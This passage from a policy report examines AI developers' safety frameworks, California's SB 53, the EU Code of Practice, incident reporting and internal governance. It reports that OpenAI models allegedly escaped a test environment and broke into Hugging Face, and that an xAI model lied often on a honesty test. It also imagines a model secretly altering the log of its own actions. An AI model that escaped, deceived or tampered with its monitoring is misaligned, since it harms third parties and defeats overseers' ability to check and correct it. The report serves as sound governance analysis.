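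| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
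| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of all combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

An imaginary company that copied the best provision from any of the 12 on every criterion would score 54% (last row). That is three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing anything new. The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because banks and nuclear operators already have risk officers and audit departments that AI developers could imitate. Even the imaginary company would score only 39% for risk analysis, where the necessary methods may not exist yet.

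Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard and scored only what companies described in their frameworks, not whether the processes were any good. A careful company with a brief document could therefore score worse than a careless one with a long document. The low scores do not mean that the companies were breaking the law or running unsafe tests. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

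The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which covers other safety practices as well as frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues found similar weaknesses across the industry in how well the promises limit what a company can do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" when discussing pausing.

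Some commitments also depended on what rivals did. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat, and Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. If one developer lowers its standards, these clauses may allow others to do the same.

The other large developers' frameworks had different strengths. Meta described specific attacks it wanted to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected company network. Microsoft explained its governance in more detail than any other company and promised reviews every six months, but tied for the lowest score for identifying risks. xAI wrote some concrete threat scenarios but scored only 5% for its plans to deal with risks.

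These results predate most of the legal documents, so they serve as a baseline. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP because they considered it more comprehensive than the company's compliance framework. OpenAI's compliance framework did not exist yet. Scoring both compliance frameworks on the same criteria would show how much each company is willing to promise when the promise is enforceable.

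### Revisions that weakened commitments

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and each made some commitments weaker or vaguer. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so.

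Google DeepMind's safety policy had defined one threshold for automated AI research by comparison with the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024, giving a doubling of that rate as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

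These revisions came as the European duties began and California was preparing SB 53. They are consistent with lawyers removing promises that might soon become enforceable, but the companies may also have been responding to competition or have learned that their original thresholds were badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes and noted that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice.

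### Alleged departures from company policies

Gallagher describes three releases in which, in her view, a company failed to follow its own policy. The companies' replies also come from her account.

The first concerns OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. OpenAI classified the model's cyber abilities as "High". According to Gallagher, the Preparedness Framework required models at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's safety report acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the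 wording was not ambiguous.

Google faced a similar complaint the same month. It had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

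xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

In each case, the company interpreted its own policy as permitting the release, and no independent body could overrule it beforehand. xAI's release also came before SB 53 applied. Gallagher presents all three releases as departures from company policies and does not accuse the companies of breaking SB 53.

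The OpenAI dispute shows why it matters which document a developer uses as its framework under SB 53. Since May 2026, OpenAI has used its Frontier Governance Framework, which does not say that a given cyber tier requires safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI released another model in similar circumstances, critics could accuse it of breaking the Preparedness Framework, but they would find it harder to show that it had broken its SB 53 framework.

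### SB 53's first year and the case against OpenAI

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) review California's approach a year after SB 53 passed. They describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check the companies' claims. They call the law a critical first step, but say California still has to decide how much detail to require in frameworks and needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents.

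This suggests the state has made less progress on verification than on disclosure. The report gives advice on how to make the law work and does not assess companies' compliance. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI models also relies on older law. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" as well as deceptive practices, so a breach of another statute could in principle support the first claim. News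 reports of the complaint do not mention SB 53.

Bonta's case depends partly on what OpenAI told the public. In the complaint, he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls but ignored or missed signs that they had escaped (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His office also says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about such incidents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

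OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and continued to work with Bonta's office. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September, two months before the suit. No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times UK reported on the suit.

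If the state wins, developers could be liable for misleading statements in any public document, including a voluntary policy. That would reduce the legal advantage of keeping ambitious promises out of the compliance framework. It could also give companies a reason to make fewer promises anywhere. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum. But it is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from any misconduct, which could cost OpenAI much more than the fines.

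### The Commission's requests for information

The EU's AI Office has begun enforcement by requesting information from AI companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office gained its enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two groups of requests. The first group concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the office.

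The Commission has not named the companies. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the leading developers had to provide information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies sent replies about safety, whereas Mondaq reports that the requests to this group concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and Euractiv also mentions many copyright requests, which suggests that only a smaller group received the safety questions.

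A request allows the Commission to compare a developer's public text with its internal documents, but it does not mean that the company has broken the law. A company risks a fine if it supplies incorrect or misleading information, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the company's answers are insufficient. The Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations and can restrict or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For a developer mainly concerned with European sales, the power to remove a model from the market may matter more than any clause in its framework.

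### Low minimums and quiet changes

Gallagher argues that the laws have encouraged companies to promise as little as possible in the documents that bind them. Her main example is Anthropic's compliance framework, which she considers much thinner than the RSP. She expects an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance because the framework is so easy to satisfy. Stelling and colleagues chose to score the RSP rather than the framework, which supports her view that the voluntary policy contained more, but does not establish her further claim that Anthropic designed the framework to minimise its commitments.

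Anthropic argues that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as models become more capable or competition grows. This is true of the practices the law requires, so a large developer can no longer take its framework off its website or release a new model without a report. But a developer can still weaken the individual commitments in its framework if it does so openly.

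Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause shows the limits of both arguments. As Stelling and colleagues note, the company explained the change publicly and at length. SB 53 did not require that explanation, because the commitment was in the voluntary policy. If Anthropic had used the RSP as its legal framework, it could still have dropped the commitment after giving its reasons. So the separate compliance document did not make the change possible, but it did mean that Anthropic never risked a fine for breaking the commitment while it lasted.

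Gallagher's criticism is stronger when it is about the content of the frameworks. A legal duty to follow a framework achieves little if the framework is vague, and an outside audit does not solve this if the auditor can only check vague promises. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, defends SB 53's lack of detailed rules by arguing that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators may be the wrong people to write the standards, and would give the task to an independent expert body under government supervision, as the United States does with accounting standards.

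California's Attorney General cannot fill the gap by regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, legislators removed his rulemaking power from the final version of SB 53 and left the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law. New York's new office will be able to make rules from 2027, and could use them to set how specific a developer's thresholds and safeguards must be.

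## How regulation changes internal governance

Regulation has so far changed AI developers' internal governance less than their published policies. By 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI already had people who assessed the risks of each release, a board-level body that reviewed their decisions and a way for staff to report concerns. The new laws have since added deadlines for reporting incidents to governments, and OpenAI has made particular companies within its group responsible for compliance. The most direct legal intervention in a developer's structure came under charity law in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure after it agreed to keep its safety committee under the control of its nonprofit parent.

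### The Code's model and the developers' starting point

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice gives a detailed account of how a developer should divide responsibility for systemic risk. It describes four jobs:

- Oversight: supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk.
- Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring: helping the people who own the risks and checking how they manage them.
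- Assurance: telling the board, or another independent body, whether the whole process is adequate.

A signatory can divide these jobs to suit its structure, but the Code describes an arrangement that counts as compliant. A board committee or independent body handles oversight, and the executives who run research or product development own the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and cannot also run research or product development. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, provides assurance. Under this arrangement, a head of research who wanted to release a model could not be the only executive judging whether it was safe.

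Signatories also agree that their boards will check whether risk teams have enough people, money, information and computing power. These teams need computing power to test a model, and research teams may want the same chips to train the next one.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared developers' 2025 frameworks with these provisions. The table summarises its findings.

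| Company | Who decides on a release | Who advises or monitors | Who oversees | Channel for staff concerns | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust | Anonymous reports to the officer and the board | Security audits; a roughly yearly outside review of procedures |
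| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse decisions | Raising Concerns Policy | Outside security audits for models rated "High" |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils approve the response to a dangerous model | AGI Safety Council | The same councils | None mentioned | Only as an example of a safeguard |
| Meta | A leadership team, members not named | Unclear | The same leadership team | None mentioned | None mentioned |
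| xAI | Not defined | Staff who each own a risk | None identified | Staff may contact government agencies about imminent threats | None mentioned |

The entries for Google DeepMind come from an older version of its framework because the company later removed the councils' names. A company with a blank entry may still have had the structure. For example, a large company may have a complaints line for all its staff but not mention it in a document about AI risk.

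A developer can also have some internal governance before it has a public safety policy. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, had no public safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute recorded 20 to 30 technical staff on the company's safety teams. Z.ai also had a written policy of telling a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk.

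CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter as a whole, including its provisions on testing models and estimating risk, set a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. Anthropic and OpenAI were already fairly close to the Code on the division of responsibility, while Meta and xAI had described much less. All five companies fell short on assurance. The Code expects someone to tell the board whether the company's whole approach to systemic risk is adequate, but even the audits at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly concerned security or procedure.

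### Risk officers and advisory groups

Anthropic's post of Responsible Scaling Officer predates the laws. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company expanded the officer's duties in October 2024, nine months before the EU published the Code. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer also monitors whether the work has enough resources, interprets the policy and receives reports of possible breaches.

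Anthropic's policy gives the officer a lot of authority for one person. It describes the officer only as a designated member of staff, so it would allow the head of research to hold the post. Under the Code's model arrangement, the head of research could not be the executive who monitors risk, but Anthropic could still comply by giving the monitoring job to someone else.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from several parts of the company, does the equivalent work. It reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them. The compliance framework of May 2026 keeps the group's advisory role. In it, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and says that the group's recommendations inform this justification. The law therefore helped create a written record that a regulator could check for advice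 the leadership did not follow. Signatories to the Code are also expected to explain to the AI Office how they decided to go ahead with each model.

The framework's section on responsibility is less than a page long and names companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC, the American operating company, is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the Code, and its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". The section clearly assigns only one of the Code's four jobs, oversight, to a particular body. The framework is a public summary, so the version for the AI Office may name the people who do the other three.

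European regulation has given the directors of an Irish subsidiary a formal role in AI safety. OpenAI does not say in the framework whether the directors can stop a release. If they cannot, they may mainly receive reports about decisions that executives have made in California, though the arrangement still gives European officials a board to question.

OpenAI's lawyers have also gained a role in revising the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and senior executives can propose changes. The legal department then runs the process and determines which updates the company needs to make. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board oversee material changes. The legal department's role gives it considerable influence over what OpenAI promises, though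 not necessarily over which models it releases.

A job title in a framework does not show how much support its holder has. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, two months after the framework gave the team's head a formal role. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An outsider who read only the framework could not tell which account was right.

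### One incident, from detection to report

Before SB 53, companies' promises to notify governments often covered dangerous model abilities rather than incidents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic protections. Google DeepMind planned to share information with governments if a model reached one of the company's danger thresholds. OpenAI had no written duty to notify anyone outside the company if tests showed that a model exceeded OpenAI's limit for unacceptable risk.

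The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. It defines four kinds, three of which involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

Suppose OpenAI uses an unreleased model to write software, and the model secretly alters the program that records its actions, but nobody is hurt. OpenAI's framework and SB 53 set out what should happen next.

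1. Someone detects the problem. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as possible sources. Here, the company needs a second record that the model could not alter, and someone who is responsible for noticing that the two records differ.

2. Staff decide how serious it is. OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets out how to assess whether an event is a safety incident, how to rate its severity and which teams to notify. If the model is still running, someone must have the authority to cut off its access, even if a research team needs it for a deadline.

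3. A response team investigates. It looks for the cause, the extent and the effects, and contains the problem. The investigators need access to the model, the logs and the people who trained it.

4. The company decides whether the law applies. This step needs both lawyers and engineers, because the legal definition depends on technical questions. They have to decide whether the model's behaviour was deceptive, whether it happened outside a test and whether it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If they disagree, somebody senior must settle the matter before the deadline.

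5. The company reports to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report later, so it does not have to finish the investigation first.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours, and to a different authority suited to the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency. If the model in the example had gained control of a hospital's equipment, OpenAI would need someone on duty who could recognise the danger and call for help. A committee that meets once a month could not do this, so the 24-hour rule requires a developer to delegate some authority in advance, although SB 53 does not specify to whom.

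The 15-day deadline is less strict than it looks because the statute does not define "discovering". If a monitor flagged the altered records on Monday but the lawyers took ten days to classify the event, OpenAI might argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when they finished. A regulator would probably reply that the company knew the relevant facts on Monday. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, a company that investigates slowly may gain time.

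The Code's reporting process lasts longer than California's. A signatory updates its initial report at least every four weeks while a serious incident remains unresolved. It sends a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keeps the records for at least five years. Following the Code therefore requires staff who stay with a case for months, whereas a capable lawyer and a few engineers could meet California's deadline.

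The public cannot yet see how well these processes work. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymous, combined data. The summary may show how often developers report incidents, but it probably won't show which developers report late. OpenAI also does not say when it adopted its response plan, so the plan may be older than the law.

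### Channels for staff concerns

Under SB 53, California's anonymous channel covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests whether a model can help with biological weapons is covered, but a salesperson who notices a customer's suspicious questions may not be. The salesperson would then have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report breaches of the law.

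SB 53 makes it easier for covered employees to report concerns internally than externally. They can use the company's channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. To be protected when they contact the Attorney General or a federal authority, they need reasonable cause for that belief. They can also report violations of SB 53 either internally or externally.

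The rules also protect employees from retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and make the developer pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Managers therefore have a reason to consult lawyers before dismissing anyone who has raised a concern.

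Anthropic and OpenAI had channels for staff complaints before SB 53. Anthropic's policy now gives staff a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates, and SB 53 also requires large developers to inform their directors quarterly. The law may have influenced Anthropic's schedule, but the company says it addresses legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents.

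Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the full text of its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. This is useful because employees can challenge an assessment only if they have seen it. SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

Recent dismissals at OpenAI suggest that a formal channel for raising concerns may not be enough to make employees feel safe speaking up. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and other advisory bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the company's working norms and that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which cites CNBC. The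 public accounts come from the two sides and do not establish whether anyone broke the law.

Korbak and colleagues were especially concerned about their freedom to work with outside safety organisations, which they said OpenAI had previously encouraged. SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not mention discussions with independent researchers. A developer could therefore run the anonymous channel as the law requires while restricting the informal contacts that staff use to test their concerns.

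### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. A nonprofit controlled the business that built OpenAI's models, and OpenAI wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered in the state, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

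In December 2024, OpenAI proposed separating its nonprofit from its business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, describes it as an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside a separate nonprofit for philanthropy. The nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, including the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

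The final conditions let the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee review how OpenAI handles safety in developing and deploying models, and require changes. The committee can also halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The California, New York and Illinois statutes do not give anyone inside a developer this power.

Other conditions protect the committee from commercial pressure. Its chair, who was Zico Kolter when the agreement took effect, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair can attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

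OpenAI's safety committee already had most of its authority before the company's 2025 agreement with California's Attorney General. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) traces the committee's powers to a decision by the nonprofit's board on 15 September 2024, and says that the committee could already halt releases. The agreement added a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety, in line with existing practice. OpenAI must also notify the Attorney General before making any material change to the committee's authority.

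The attorneys general changed a great deal in OpenAI's first restructuring plan, but little compared with its 2024 structure. The plan is the better baseline for measuring their influence because it shows what OpenAI proposed before they intervened. The agreement is an example of codification applied to structure instead of policy. OpenAI had been free to change the committee's powers as it wished, and the agreement made that much harder.

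The agreement also requires the company's senior managers to be available to meet the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, such as a change in the company's control or mission. The Attorney General can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court hears any disputes.

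Observers disagree about how much the committee can do. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Both could be right, because Bartlett was describing the committee's formal powers and Weissman was describing the nonprofit's past conduct.

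The agreement itself gives some reason for Weissman's concern. Only the committee's chair and one other nonprofit director have to stay off the company's board, so many of the same people can serve on both boards. OpenAI must give these directors yearly training on their duty to the mission, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

The best test would be a release that managers wanted and the committee stopped. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee. The committee may have had no part in the decision, or it may have influenced it without a vote, since managers have little reason to propose a release they expect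 a committee to block.

### Outside auditors and the White House accord

In 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly amended SB 53 to require yearly third-party audits starting in 2030. It chose that date to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the requirement from the final law. Illinois has since made audits compulsory from 2028, so the shortage of auditors that worried California's legislators may become a practical problem sooner.

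Anthropic already had a form of external audit. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer checks, for example, whether Anthropic produced a report when it had promised to, but not whether the report's conclusions were correct. The company therefore has some experience of being audited, but a good result is only weak evidence that its models are safe.

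In 2026, Anthropic added a more thorough kind of review, in which outside experts read a largely unredacted Risk Report and publish their views on its reasoning, its evidence and what Anthropic left out of the public version. The experts and their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the organisation should not depend on work from AI companies to survive. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management that helps choose its directors, has had the power to approve the reviewers and request a review.

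Anthropic has to hold a full review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The company calls the process an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. The Illinois law will require an audit every year, whatever a company's models can do.

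The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks for both an auditor and a board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it alongside President Trump. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
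- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

This is close to the Code's division of responsibility. The internal team resembles the Code's support and monitoring function, and the auditor and committee provide assurance and oversight. The structure that American companies have accepted from a president who opposes strict regulation is therefore much like the one European officials had already described in the Code. But the AI Act backs the Code, while the accord creates no new legal duty.

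The accord also leaves out details an auditor would need. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards. So two companies could hire auditors who ask quite different questions, and both could claim to have kept their promise. The accord's four clauses, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), contain no deadline and no requirement to publish the results.

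The accord's committee is weaker than OpenAI's. It oversees the controls and ensures that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not give it the power to stop a release. OpenAI would therefore have to change little to comply. Meta and xAI may have more to do, because neither identified a board committee for AI risk in its 2025 framework. They could create one or give the job to an existing committee, such as the audit committee. Using an existing committee would be quicker, but its members might know little about AI.

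The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Even without such a law, a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face a penalty in California under SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

### Why new offices may change little

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea of decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that an organisation gains legitimacy by adopting the structures that society expects of it, whether or not they improve its work. If an expected structure gets in the way, the organisation can keep it for show and separate it from daily decisions. This is easiest when nobody inspects the work closely and everyone assumes that colleagues are acting in good faith.

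A developer could have an advisory group with almost no influence, even if everything the company said about the group were true. The company's framework would mention the group, which would meet before every release and write a careful recommendation. But managers would set the release date before the meeting and leave the group too little time to ask for more tests.

Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) explains why laws can encourage organisations to create offices and procedures that show they are trying to comply. She used a survey of 346 organisations to study how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but did not clearly define compliance, it emphasised procedures over results, and enforcement was weak. Many employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. The people in those offices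 then helped decide what compliance meant in practice. Edelman called such offices symbolic structures, but did not claim that they never had any effect.

AI law shares several of these features. The state laws do not define good governance, and California's fines are small for the largest companies. The Code describes a set of positions that counts as compliance with its measure on responsibilities, so a signatory could focus on filling them.

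The Code provides some protection against governance roles that exist only on paper. It calls for adequate resources, and its signs of a healthy risk culture include whether staff use the reporting channels and whether they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. These signs are better evidence than an organisation chart because they concern what people do, but the Code gives them only as examples, and a company can choose others.

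Interviews with AI ethics staff in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) show how decoupling can happen in technology companies. Sanna Ali and colleagues found that companies' ethics policies were often separate from both practice and results. Ethics staff struggled to get attention when everyone else was trying to launch products. They also found it hard to express their concerns in the metrics managers used to set goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they depended on. Raising a problem could put their careers at risk.

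The study covered ethics work in technology companies, not how frontier developers' safety teams respond to the new laws. Safety staff may have an advantage over ethics staff because they can often measure what worries them, such as how well a model finds flaws in software. If their company sets a threshold in advance, they can also cite that number. But they face the same pressure from launch dates, and the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team suggests that reorganisation could be a problem for them too.

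### How formal roles can gain power

Corporate privacy officers are the best-known example of a compliance role that gained real influence. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed leading chief privacy officers in the United States for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). Many of the officers had direct access to senior executives and helped design new products, even though American privacy law was fragmented and often weak.

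Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this partly to how regulators used vague laws. The Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices without first publishing detailed rules. Companies therefore needed someone who could judge what the commission and the public would accept next. State laws also required companies to tell people when hackers had stolen their data, which made failures expensive and embarrassing. Privacy officers could point to a competitor's bad publicity when they asked for money or objected to a product. They also formed a profession, with associations where they shared methods and learned what other companies did.

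Their later comparison of five countries, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), found similar influence in Germany but less in France and Spain, where companies tended to treat privacy as legal paperwork. This suggests that more detailed legal requirements do not always give compliance staff more power. The research is limited because Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with strong reputations, who probably had more influence than most, and relied largely on the officers' own accounts. Including officers in important meetings also does not necessarily improve privacy.

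Edelman describes vague law leading to largely symbolic offices, while Bamberger and Mulligan describe it leading to influential ones. The consequences of failure may explain the difference. Privacy officers gained influence when regulators could punish a company unexpectedly and the public learned about its mistakes. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on similarly broad laws, so it could give AI safety staff more influence too. Any executive who had dismissed a safety warning would then have to consider how that decision might look in court.

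SB 53's incident reports are less likely to help safety officers. A company that loses customers' data has to tell the customers, but a developer whose model deceives it reports confidentially to a state office. Its safety officer therefore cannot learn much from other developers' reports, or warn colleagues that the public will read about the incident. The Illinois audits may give safety officers more leverage from 2028, because the company will have to publish a summary of the auditor's findings.

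## Which changes first

Whether a company's public safety policies or its internal governance changes first depends partly on how an observer dates each change. New policies and new structures both take weeks or months of drafting, meetings and hiring, so an observer who dated one by its first draft and the other by its final announcement could make either appear to come first. A fair comparison needs one rule for dating both kinds of change at every company, based on public dates.

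### How to date a change

A policy changes on the day the company publishes the new text. A structure changes when a person is appointed, a charter gives a body its powers, or that person or body makes its first documented decision, whichever comes first. Suppose a company appoints a head of risk on 1 March and publishes a new safety policy on 1 April, and the head of risk first blocks a release on 1 May. The structure changed 31 days before the policy, even if outsiders only noticed in May.

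A law has up to three dates: adoption, when the final text is settled; application, when the duties begin; and enforcement, when an authority can impose penalties. California's SB 53 began to apply on 1 January 2026, 94 days after the governor signed it, and the Attorney General could enforce it from the same day. In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later, on 2 August 2026.

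The lag is the company's date minus the law's date, so it is negative if the company acted first. Anticipatory change is easiest to recognise between a law's adoption and its application, when the company knows what it will have to do. A company can also react to a bill before adoption, but an early date is weak evidence that it did, so the observer needs another sign, such as wording borrowed from the bill.

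### When the documents appeared

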